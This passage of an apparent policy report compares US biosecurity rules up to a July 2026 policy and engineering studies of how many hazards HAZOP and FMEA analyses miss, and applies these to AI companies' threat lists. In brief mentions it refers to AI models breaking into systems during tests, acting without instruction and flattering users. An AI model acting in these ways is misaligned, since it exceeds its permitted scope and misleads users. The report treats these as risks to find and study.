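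This advice partly conflicts with scenario-based threat modelling. Testing a capability directly could reveal a danger that no scenario describes, but evaluators cannot test everything a model can do, so they still need some idea of which abilities lead to harm. Pannu and colleagues therefore prioritize abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and they acknowledge that testing for every possible biological accident or crime would be a significant challenge. The surest way to find out whether a biological design from a model works is to make it in a laboratory, but this creates the risk that the test is meant to prevent, so evaluators have to rely on proxies here too.

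Their proposal replaces a list of pathogens with a list of capabilities, which should stay useful for longer because it can cover organisms that nobody has yet discovered or made. But it widens the search only within biology, so a developer that followed it perfectly would learn nothing about how well a model can persuade voters or whether it would break into a real company's systems during a test.

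## US biology policies that replace the list with a general test

Since 2017 the US government has also issued three biology policies that depend less on named organisms. Under these policies, officials judge an experiment partly or wholly by what it might produce. The newest, from July 2026, has no agent list. It covers research that the older rules missed, but even scientists who want strict rules complain that its scope is unclear.

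### The 2017 framework

In December 2017 the US health department adopted a framework for funding research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are microbes that scientists have altered and that are likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. The framework named no organisms, and extra review depended on whether officials could reasonably anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use such a pathogen.

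The framework ended a pause in federal funding for such experiments, as BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses* reported. Klotz and Koblentz, members of an arms control group's panel of scientists, thought the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process could be stronger.

Officials had already struggled with such predictions during the pause. In May 2016 the research organisation EcoHealth told NIH that its Chinese partners had combined parts of SARS-like coronaviruses into new viruses. It proposed to run infection experiments with them and to insert pieces of bat coronaviruses into the virus that causes MERS, another severe respiratory disease. NIH managers referred the plan to an in-house committee to decide whether it was "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily.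 The committee let the experiments go ahead despite concerns, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account of released emails by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. Nobody can be sure what a new combination of viruses will do before someone makes it, so the decision depended on the judgment of experts who worked for the agency funding the research.

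The 2017 framework's definition caused a separate problem. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that the government's biosecurity advisory board wanted to extend reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. COVID-19 kills a much smaller share of patients than smallpox or Ebola, but it caused a global disaster because it spreads so easily. A general test can therefore miss a danger if it uses the wrong property. But it is easier to fix than a list of agents, because changing one condition covers every similar organism at once.

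A general test can also cover too much. Critics thought that the board's 2023 proposals might cover studies of common cold viruses and herpesviruses, according to The Dispatch's *New U.S. Rules for Dangerous Pathogen Research, Explained*. The White House chose a narrower version in May 2024, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), an article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

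### The 2024 policy

The 2024 policy used both a list and a general test. Its first category, dual-use research of concern, kept an agent list but made it much longer. NIH described the list as covering all select agents, every agent in NIH's highest risk group and most of those in the next group down, with additions possible in later updates. The second category used a general test for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whatever the organism.

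Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pushed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways than the old guidance". Many of the people who would have to apply it disagreed. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants could not tell which experiments the policy covered, and one asked how anyone was supposed to define "reasonably". Another said the ambiguity had left many colleagues "almost catatonic" and unsure even how to train people.

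One participant pointed out that scientists change the host range of low-risk microbes "all the time", and that reviewing every *E. coli* experiment on campus would be a lot of work. Ordinary *E. coli* was not on the 2024 agent list, so the participant had probably misread the policy. But the worry became more realistic in 2026, when the government dropped the list.

The participants wanted more than a return to an agent list. One described a stalemate in which people need a list for guidance, but then assume that anything outside it is "automatically okay". Others suggested replacing words such as "likely" with defined levels of confidence, like those in intelligence reports, or asked for real cases that showed what worried the government. The participants were invited, and their own workload was at stake. They met seven months before the policy was due to take effect, so they were describing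 problems they expected. Their confusion is still good evidence that the wording is unclear, because interpreting such rules is their job.

### The 2025 order and the halted projects

The 2024 policy was never tested in practice, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain countries and to suspend such work elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Several experts called the wording vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while Lipsitch gave it cautious support. The replacement was due in 2025 but did not appear until July 2026.

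In the meantime NIH suspended dozens of projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards in July 2025, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. NIH said in 2026 that 40 projects halted the year before would stay paused, and about half of these involve tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal *Science*.

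Many scientists consider tuberculosis an odd target, because it spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Twelve of the 22 awards fell under the order's clause on making a microbe resistant to treatment. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist drugs, persist despite treatment or evade the immune system, and others tried to weaken the bacterium.

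The clause has some basis, since tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year and a strain that no drug could treat would be a grave threat. Whether it should apply to these experiments depends on how likely they were to produce such a strain, and Treatment Action Group is not a neutral judge of that because it wants the funding restored. The suspension of some antibody studies is harder to defend, since those projects did not involve direct work with pathogens.

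The wording was only partly to blame. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said its leaders had asked staff at its infectious disease institute for every project that could meet the definition. The staff cut the list to the projects they judged actually met it. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a pause. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that this added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

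NIH therefore chose to pause first and assess later, and its own experts would have halted fewer projects under the same definition. But the broad definition made the pause possible, because the tuberculosis bacterium was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, no official could have stopped these studies as dual-use research of concern.

### What the July 2026 policy covers

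The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, replaces the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. In it, the government describes the change as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It is the first of these policies to prohibit a type of research outright.

The policy covers any "biological agent", a term it takes from criminal law and extends to toxins. The term includes any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food or supplies, or damage natural resources. Bread mould would qualify. Federal agencies may not fund research with such an agent if it meets two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

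- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and the loss of trade in an important farm product. An information hazard, meaning knowledge that others could misuse, can also count.

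| Policy | Organisms | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named agents | One of seven effects, and a general definition of concern | Plan to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Any pathogen | Work expected to make or use an altered version likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | Review before funding |
| 2024, first category | A much longer agent list | A listed effect, and potential for misuse | Extra review (withdrawn before it took effect) |
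| 2024, second category | Any pathogen | Enhanced pandemic potential | Extra review (withdrawn before it took effect) |
| 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | One of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | No federal funding, or outside review if the project might qualify |

Researchers have to identify such work themselves. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether a project meets or might meet the definition, and attest to the answer in writing. If it does or might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits. A new independent body then reviews any such project that an agency is considering, normally within 90 days, to make sure it won't become banned research. Each year, the same body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists reported no problem.

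The duty continues after funding. A scientist whose work may have met the definition must stop that work immediately and report it within 24 hours. Failing to "recognize and report" even unanticipated results can lead to the loss of current grants and up to five years without federal life sciences funding.

These rules would do better than the 2012 policy on the cases it missed. Making H2N2 influenza more transmissible would clearly produce a listed outcome and could cause a pandemic, so agencies could not fund it. Recreating horsepox might come under the clause on extinct agents, if knowing how to build a poxvirus counts as a potential danger to society. The mousepox researchers could honestly have attested that their project was safe, because the result surprised them, but they would have had to stop and report once they saw the mice die. Requiring scientists to reassess is therefore a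 useful addition to a test that depends on prediction, though punishing them for failing to recognise a surprise is harsher.

The policy also deliberately leaves out some dangers. Researchers may use software to design new biological agents, unless an institution, person or country on a government list of concerns is involved. The ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must check all their research and report privately funded work of this kind each year, but the policy only encourages others to adopt similar checks. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

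### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. Natural organisms build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each building block. A mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. They urged others not to create such bacteria.

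The 2026 policy mentions mirror life only in a footnote to the first of the seven outcomes, repeated in the definitions: "This includes creation of mirror organisms." The government gives no reasons for the footnote, but it followed 19 months of public debate that began with the warning. When the policy appeared, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, according to 虎嗅网, and some scientists thought a ban was premature.

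None of the earlier agent lists would have covered mirror life. It was not among the 15 agents listed in 2012, and officials could have added it to the 2024 list only after someone had told them about the danger. The 2017 framework would also have fit poorly, because it dealt with enhanced versions of pathogens, and scientists would build a mirror bacterium from new components. The advisory board's 2007 proposal included novel pathogens, so it might have covered mirror life.

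The 2026 policy is not limited to particular organisms, but it applies only to seven listed outcomes, so officials had to add the footnote naming mirror organisms. Six of the outcomes involve changing an agent or its hosts, and the seventh involves bringing back an old agent. Creating a mirror bacterium would do neither, so without the footnote a researcher could reasonably argue that the ban did not apply. The footnote covers the "creation" of mirror organisms but does not settle whether earlier steps, such as making mirror-image versions of a cell's machinery, also count.

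### The reception

Lipsitch, who had praised the specificity of the 2024 policy, found the new one much harder to judge. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), he said the ways officials could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries weight because he wants stricter controls. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said she thought the policy was intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Nobody can verify that intention from the text, but the penalties give scientists a reason to avoid borderline work. Gronvall also pointed out that researchers run experiments because they cannot predict the results.

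The text supports the complaint about vagueness. A "substantial risk" of a listed outcome leads to a ban, while a project that "could potentially" produce one can still get funding after review. The government defined "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood as judged by relevant experts, and excluded outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. That definition is close to what some workshop participants wanted. But the government did not define "substantial risk", so the boundary between review and the ban is unclear. Its position on benefits is also unclear. In the introduction, it rules out the most dangerous research "in any circumstance", but in a footnote it tells readers to weigh the possible benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments.

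The American Society for Microbiology argued that the broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does allow a review within 30 days for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, if the benefits exceed the risks. This review would help after an outbreak begins but do less for the basic research that prepares for one.

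Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the policy by arguing that funding agencies would no longer judge research they fund. This independence is the policy's clearest improvement on the earlier rules. In 2016 NIH staff judged an experiment that NIH was funding, and Reason (2025) had criticised the 2024 policy for leaving such decisions with the agencies. A single body can also apply the definition consistently and build up a record of decisions for scientists to consult, though its independence does not make the definition clearer. The policy requires the body to publish its recommendations every year.

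Much depends on guidance that had not appeared by late November 2026. Funding agencies had 120 days to explain the rules to institutions, until 17 November, or 25 November if counted from the public release. The policy separately gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their own guidance. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School was still advising institutions to watch for agency guidance in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes, which showed none from NIH on this policy. The suspended projects stay paused until the guidance and the review process are in place, so some scientists have now waited more than a year for a decision on whether their work is dangerous.

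### Why the policy still contains a list

The government removed the agent list but kept a list of outcomes, because a general test alone would give scientists too few specifics to check their work against. Almost any work on a pathogen might conceivably harm society. A microbiologist can more easily judge whether an experiment is meant to change which hosts a virus infects than whether it might damage the economy. The outcome list also helps scientists anticipate what the government will punish, which matters more when they risk a ban than when they risk an extra review.

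Lists remain in use wherever officials need certainty. The select agent rules and export controls, which list specific organisms, stay in force alongside the policy. Officials must also publish a list of foreign entities of concern and review it at least once a year. A university can check a foreign partner against such a list far more easily than it could apply a general test of trustworthiness.

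The burden a general test imposes depends heavily on what happens to the projects it flags. In NIH's earlier reviews of its own past research, experts cleared nearly everything that the first screening had flagged, with no added burden. The 2025 order used similarly broad language, but NIH suspended projects that might qualify before anyone had finished assessing them. False alarms that would have taken reviewers a few hours to clear instead stopped research for months. The 2026 policy restores a stage of review between the first suspicion and the ban, though the review body will need enough staff to handle every borderline project in the country within 90 days.

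NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend a related set of rules, on laboratory safety, to all research involving biohazards. To limit the burden, the level of oversight would depend on the risk, and low-risk work would require less paperwork. NIH also asks whether its existing risk groups, which sort microbes by how dangerous they are, should remain the starting point when scientists alter those microbes. If it keeps them, NIH would use a list of organisms for the first, quick decision, but not to decide which research to review.

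## Experiments on how many hazards analysts miss

Nobody knows what share of dangerous research the US biology lists missed, because nobody counted the dangerous experiments that went unreviewed. Researchers in engineering have come closer to such a figure. Since the 1980s, they have compared separate teams' hazard lists for the same system and checked such lists against real accidents. A single analysis often missed a third or more of the hazards, even when trained people followed a systematic method.

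### How HAZOP and FMEA work

Most of these studies tested one of two methods. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team looks for ways a process could depart from its design. The British chemical company ICI developed it in 1963, according to *Ontological Analysis* (Ladkin, 2005), and other industries have since adopted it. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes the procedure. Engineers divide a drawing of the plant into sections, such as a tank or a length of pipe. For each section, they pair guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. Each pair gives a possible deviation, such as "no flow". A team of specialists then asks what could cause each deviation, what harm could follow and whether the existing safeguards are adequate. The whole study is likely to take several weeks.

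Suppose that a pipe carries cooling water to a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Part of the team's record might look like this:

| Guide word and parameter | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No + flow | No water reaches the tank | The pump stops | The tank overheats and bursts |
| Less + flow | Too little water reaches the tank | Dirt blocks a filter | The tank heats up slowly and nobody notices |
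| Reverse + flow | Water runs backwards | Pressure drops in the supply | Dirty water enters the supply |
| More + temperature | The water arrives too warm | The chiller fails | A normal flow no longer cools the tank |

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists each component of a system, the ways it can fail and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. For the cooling system, the list might include a valve that sticks shut and a temperature sensor that reads too low, so that the controller cuts the cooling while the tank is hot. Hospitals also use FMEA, but they list the steps in a patient's care instead of components.

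Both methods should find the pump that stops, but both can miss an operator who misreads a working gauge and closes the water valve. A team that studies components may never think of this, because nothing has broken. A HAZOP team will find it only if someone suggests it as a cause of "no flow". The guide words direct attention, but the team still has to supply the causes from its own knowledge. In his 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas identified this reliance on people's knowledge as one of the main reasons for omissions. He found that a HAZOP search works more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm that is certain to reach every case.

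Tiredness also limits a team's search for hazards. Pasman and Rogers note in *HAZOP* that teams get much less done in the afternoon after a morning of brainstorming, so the usual advice is to meet for only half a day. They add that nobody can guarantee a team has reviewed every possibility.

### Suokas's three measures

In the 1980s people often criticised safety analyses as incomplete, but few had tested the methods scientifically, as *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) points out. Suokas proposed three measures, which Caseley, Guerra and Froome set out in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006):

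- *Reliability* = hazards that one person or team found ÷ all hazards that anyone found in the experiment
- *Coverage* = hazards that the method found ÷ all hazards found in the experiment that the method is meant to look for
- *Validity* = hazards in accident reports that the method also found ÷ all hazards in accident reports

Suokas measured reliability by having people separately analyse the same workplace or plant. He measured coverage by comparing a method with other methods, and validity by using records of actual accidents.

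Reliability and coverage compare analysts only with other analysts, so a hazard that every team in an experiment overlooks doesn't lower any team's score. Validity avoids this problem because accidents happen whether or not anyone predicted them. But collecting enough accidents takes years, and Caseley and colleagues point out that even a system's whole working life may not reveal every hazard.

Suokas found that HAZOP had 89% coverage but only 71% validity, so it did better against other analyses than against real accidents. Reliability reached 100% for hazards in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when he also counted the events that could lead to an accident and the constant conditions that made one more likely. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

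### Accidents at Finnish plants

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, applied the validity measure to a larger set of accidents. They collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 incidents from a databank. They identified the factors that contributed to each incident, then judged which of these analysts would have found by applying four methods to the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which examines mistakes in operators' tasks) and the management oversight and risk tree (a structured review of how an organisation controls risk).

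The overall validity was 0.55, so Suokas and Pyy judged that the methods would have missed almost half of the contributors. Validity was 0.66 for physical causes, 0.49 for human ones and 0.33 for those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the process state were the hardest to find. They expected an analysis to mention management problems in general terms, but seldom to identify the specific problem that contributed to an incident.

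No team carried out these analyses, so the scores are judgements about what the methods would have found. Hindsight may have raised the scores, because someone who has just read that a worker reassembled a valve incorrectly may find it hard to believe that a competent team would overlook this. The scores could also be too low if engineers had already dealt with the obvious hazards at these plants, because the remaining incidents would then mostly involve difficult ones. Either bias could affect physical, human and management causes alike, so the ranking of these three groups is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

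Some contributors to the AI incidents of 2026 were the kinds of hazard that analysts missed most often. In Anthropic's cyber tests, someone had misconfigured the network. AISI's staff had relied for too long on a risk judgement based on earlier models. A company that studies only what its models can do would be unlikely to find either problem.

Suokas and Pyy recommended more detailed studies of important human tasks and new methods for the diagnosis problem. They also wanted plants to collect operating experience systematically, because analysis at the design stage would not find everything.

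### Two contractors and one piece of equipment

Accident records are little help to a team designing something new. Caseley and colleagues found a way to estimate, before any accident occurred, how many hazards analysts had missed. The British Ministry of Defence had hired two competing contractors to design the same equipment, to be fitted to a land vehicle. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three closely related safety tasks, and the other spent 350.

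An independent safety auditor compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the project. A different auditor, who did not know the first one's results, compared the lists again at the end.

The researchers then borrowed a technique called capture-recapture from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the biologist concludes that the first catch contained about half the fish in the lake.

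For hazards, let *N* be the unknown total. The first team finds *N*₁ hazards, the second finds *N*₂, and *N*₁₂ hazards are on both lists. Assume that the second team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first team found it. The share of the first team's hazards that the second team finds should then match the share of all hazards that it finds:

*N*₁₂ / *N*₁ = *N*₂ / *N*

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

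*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

Dividing each team's count by *N* gives its estimated completeness. The table leaves out hazards from some optional extras that the project later abandoned.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
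| Estimated completeness, contractor 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Estimated completeness, contractor 2 | 49% | 88% |

At the midpoint, the formula gives 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards. The contractors had found 56 between them, which leaves 11 or 12 that neither had noticed. By the end, the estimate was 40 × 41 / 35, or about 46.9, so together they had missed about one. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the analysis had matured, and they consider finding about 85% of hazards reasonable for an early stage of a project.

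Each contractor missed hazards that look obvious. Only contractor 1 listed excessive vibration, and only contractor 2 listed inadequate ventilation. The contractors were also proposing different designs, which can have different hazards, so oversights explain only part of the midpoint difference.

The auditors also had to decide which entries meant the same thing. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, while the other wrote only "human error". Counting these as a match raises the overlap and so lowers the estimated total. Different auditors made the two comparisons, so differences in how they matched entries could explain part of the apparent improvement. The number of hazards that at least one contractor had found also fell from 56 to 46, which is surprising if the analysis was becoming more thorough, although design changes may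 have removed some hazards.

### When both teams miss the same things

The formula assumes that the teams search independently. Caseley and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a case in which one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20, all of which are also on the first team's list. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 20 = 30, so the first team appears to have found everything. It may have, but it's also possible that the second team searched quickly and noticed only the easy hazards, which the first team was bound to find as well.

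If the system actually has 100 hazards, of which 30 are easy to find and 70 are so unfamiliar that neither team thinks of them, the teams would produce the same figures and the formula would still give 30. When the same hazards are easy for both teams to find, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate is too low. If the teams deliberately look in different places, their lists will have little overlap and the estimate will be too high.

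The defence contractors' final scores of 85% and 88% are therefore probably too high. The companies did not share their lists, but they had the same requirements, followed the same standard and used similar methods, so they may have overlooked some of the same hazards.

Repeating an analysis can also leave many hazards unfound. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Assess Hazards* advises engineers to carry out several studies over the life of a project, partly because looking again in different ways is likely to reveal more. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that each study finds 95% of hazardous events. If two such studies missed events independently, together they would miss only 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). With the Finnish validity score of 55%, they would miss about 20% (0.45 × 0.45). They would miss more if the second team approached the plant in the same way as the first, so looking in different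 ways is at least as important as looking again.

### Agreement between AI companies

The same reasoning seems to apply to the threat lists in AI safety frameworks, although the engineers did not study AI companies. If one company lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and another lists those three and harmful manipulation, capture-recapture gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 categories in total, which suggests that the second company has found everything. But the formula always gives the length of the longer list when that list contains all of the shorter one, so the answer would still be 4 if both companies had overlooked ten other categories.

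AI companies are far from independent of one another. Anthropic published its framework first, so every later author could read it. Several of the largest developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on what a framework should cover, and their staff read much of the same research. Their lists would look alike whether each company had searched thoroughly and found all the main dangers or the companies had mostly borrowed from one another. Agreement between the lists is therefore weak evidence that they are complete, though it may still help with common standards, as the Forum argues.

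Two further problems make the calculation unreliable. With such short lists, a single decision about wording can change the result by half. If an analyst treated one company's "loss of control" as a different category from the other's, the overlap would fall to two and the estimate would rise to six (3 × 4 / 2). A framework also lists only the threats that a company chose to track, which may be far fewer than its analysts found. OpenAI, for example, knew about persuasion when it removed that category from its list.

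A more informative experiment would have two teams study the same model independently. The company would compare all their findings before anyone applied the criteria for inclusion. Because the teams would share much of their training and reading, the estimate of missed hazards would probably be too low, but a small overlap between their findings would be a clear warning that one team was not enough. Caseley and colleagues regard the need for two teams as the main disadvantage of their method. The Ministry of Defence had two teams because it was already paying for a competition.

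### Hospital teams that analysed the same process

The two-team experiment had less reassuring results in hospitals. In 2009, researchers recruited two teams at teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Each team carried out an FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can harm patients at the wrong dose. The teams divided the process into the same main steps, from starting treatment to stopping it. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each found 34% of what the other found. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is about 147 (50 × 50 / 17).

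Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the same teams' work against three years of incident reports from the trust. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of the 22 relevant cases (59%). Seven of the other nine involved doses that staff had failed to give, which neither team had listed even though it was the most common type of incident in the reports. The remaining two involved prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

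The result is close to the Finnish score of 55%, with the advantage that real teams did the analysis. But 22 incidents are too few for a precise figure. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. Hospital staff also don't report every mistake, and a missed dose may be easier to notice and report than a subtle error in monitoring. Even so, omitted doses are a simple and familiar problem, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain why the teams didn't list them.

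*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar comparison at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the service with the same facilitators. One group used a version of FMEA for six hours and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, a method in which facilitators ask "what if" questions about each step, and listed 61.

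Of the 61 risks on the SWIFT list, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The FMEA group rated 12 of its risks as most serious and in need of further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. Those seven included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose. Yet nine of the ten participants believed that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patients' care.

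Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that the service had about 190 risks. The two groups had found roughly 110 of them, which would leave about 80 that neither noticed. This estimate could be too high, because the groups used different methods for different lengths of time and may have tended to notice different things. Matching the risks was also difficult, and two of the researchers who first compared the lists separately reached only moderate agreement and had to discuss the disputed cases.

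A stronger finding, which does not depend on the formula, is that both workshops largely missed problems in communication with family doctors and other services. Earlier investigations of actual incidents at the service had identified these as a central problem. The diagram the workshops used showed only work that the service controlled, so anything that went wrong when a patient moved between organisations was outside the scope. Neither group mentioned needle injuries or hygiene, although the clinics take blood samples. Someone in the FMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment, but the group left it off the final list because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

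Potts and colleagues recommend that teams write down concerns that seem out of scope and regularly review whether the scope should change. This would take an AI company very little effort. For example, a tester who noticed that a model flattered users could record this even if the framework covered only weapons and cyberattacks. Someone with the authority to act on the record would then have to read it.

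Teams that find the same hazard may still disagree about how severe it is. The two defence contractors agreed on severity for 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. They differed by one level on seven and by two levels on three. On the other two, one contractor rated the hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic". Some of these disagreements reflected differences between the designs, one of which used more toxic materials.

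Teams using FMEA usually score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to set priorities. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A minor failure that happens often (3 × 8 × 8) gets the same 192 points as a grave one that happens rarely (8 × 3 × 8), so a team can find a serious hazard and then give it too low a priority.

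The hospital researchers advise combining several methods, including some based on past incidents. Few studies combine methods in radiation therapy, where errors can be fatal. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which 49 relied on a single method and 48 used FMEA.

### Completeness within a stated vocabulary

These experiments don't show whether an analysis can ever be complete. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They say that HAZOP and FMEA do not guarantee completeness, partly because both depend on "the quality of human imagination". They believe that only an approach that treats the plant and its people as one system can do better. STPA, a newer method that looks for unsafe control as well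 as broken parts, takes this approach. Pasman and Rogers are among the paper's seven authors, so its agreement with their separate article is not independent support.

Older theoretical work set a more modest goal. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argued that analysts should know exactly which types of hazard their analysis has found and which it has not investigated. He examined how far a risk analysis met this standard while a chemical plant was being built and operated. An analysis that meets the standard may still have gaps, but its users can see where those gaps are.

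Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, turned a similar idea into a procedure. He reduces the problem to two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" He agrees that HAZOP and FMEA cannot answer them on their own. But in a 2016 post to an engineers' mailing list, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, he rejects the view that completeness is impossible. He says analysts should choose an objective criterion, show that they have found every hazard it covers, and then ask what it leaves out.

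His criterion is based on the vocabulary that analysts use to describe a system. They list every object in their description, every property of those objects and every relation between them, then consider every hazard that those terms can express. Because the vocabulary is finite, another person can check that they haven't skipped anything. When the analysts need a term that isn't in the vocabulary, they add it and repeat the process in more detail.

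Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, applied this to the network that carries signals between a car's pedals, steering wheel and brakes. Their first vocabulary had 14 elements: three objects, ten properties and one relation. They combined each element with 13 HAZOP guide words, which gave 182 possible deviations, and judged 59 of them meaningful.

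Writing the deviations in a semi-formal language exposed gaps in the vocabulary. The first version had no term for the shielding that protects the network from interference, so it could not express the deviation "the network has no shielding". It could express only 32% of the deviations the analysts had identified at that stage. The second version could express 84% of those identified at its own stage, and the third, with 54 elements, 95%. These figures measure the share of the analysts' deviations that the vocabulary could express, not the share of real hazards that the analysts found, and nobody checked the results against accidents. The three researchers were evaluating their own method, and all worked for a company of which Ladkin was a director.

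The method's proponents acknowledge that it can miss hazards involving parts left out of the system's description. *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions* gives the example of a pressure tank whose diagram shows the tank, its pipes, its valves and a sensor, but no joints or rivets. An analysis of everything in the diagram could be complete in Ladkin's sense and still miss the possibility that a badly made joint gives way. Later, more detailed versions could include joints, but only if someone thought to add them.

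Bennett (2016), replying to Ladkin on the mailing list, accepted that completeness may be difficult to prove mathematically, but said that engineers only have to use their best efforts. That standard is easier to meet, but it gives an outsider much less to check. Two teams can both do their best and produce lists that mostly differ, as the hospital teams did.

Ladkin disagrees with Cameron and colleagues less than it seems. He claims completeness only within a chosen description of a system, while they are concerned with everything that could go wrong at a real plant. Whether the description itself leaves anything out remains unanswerable, but critics can argue about a page of terms more easily than about hundreds of scenarios. The method takes a lot of work, though. When Stuphorn and Sieker used it to find every pattern of attack on a system for updating car software, the analysis took 18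 person-months and was complete only for a threat model they had agreed with their clients beforehand.

An AI company could apply the same idea to its threat scenarios. It might list four sources of harm (a malicious customer, a thief who steals the model, a careless employee, and the model acting without anyone's instruction) and three stages at which harm could occur (training, testing and release). Staff could then show that they had considered each of the 12 combinations. Considering a model acting on its own during testing would have led them to ask about incidents like those of 2026. A company that listed only malicious people as sources of harm could consider every combination just as carefully and never ask about such incidents.

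## Chemical plant rules and the accidents outside their lists

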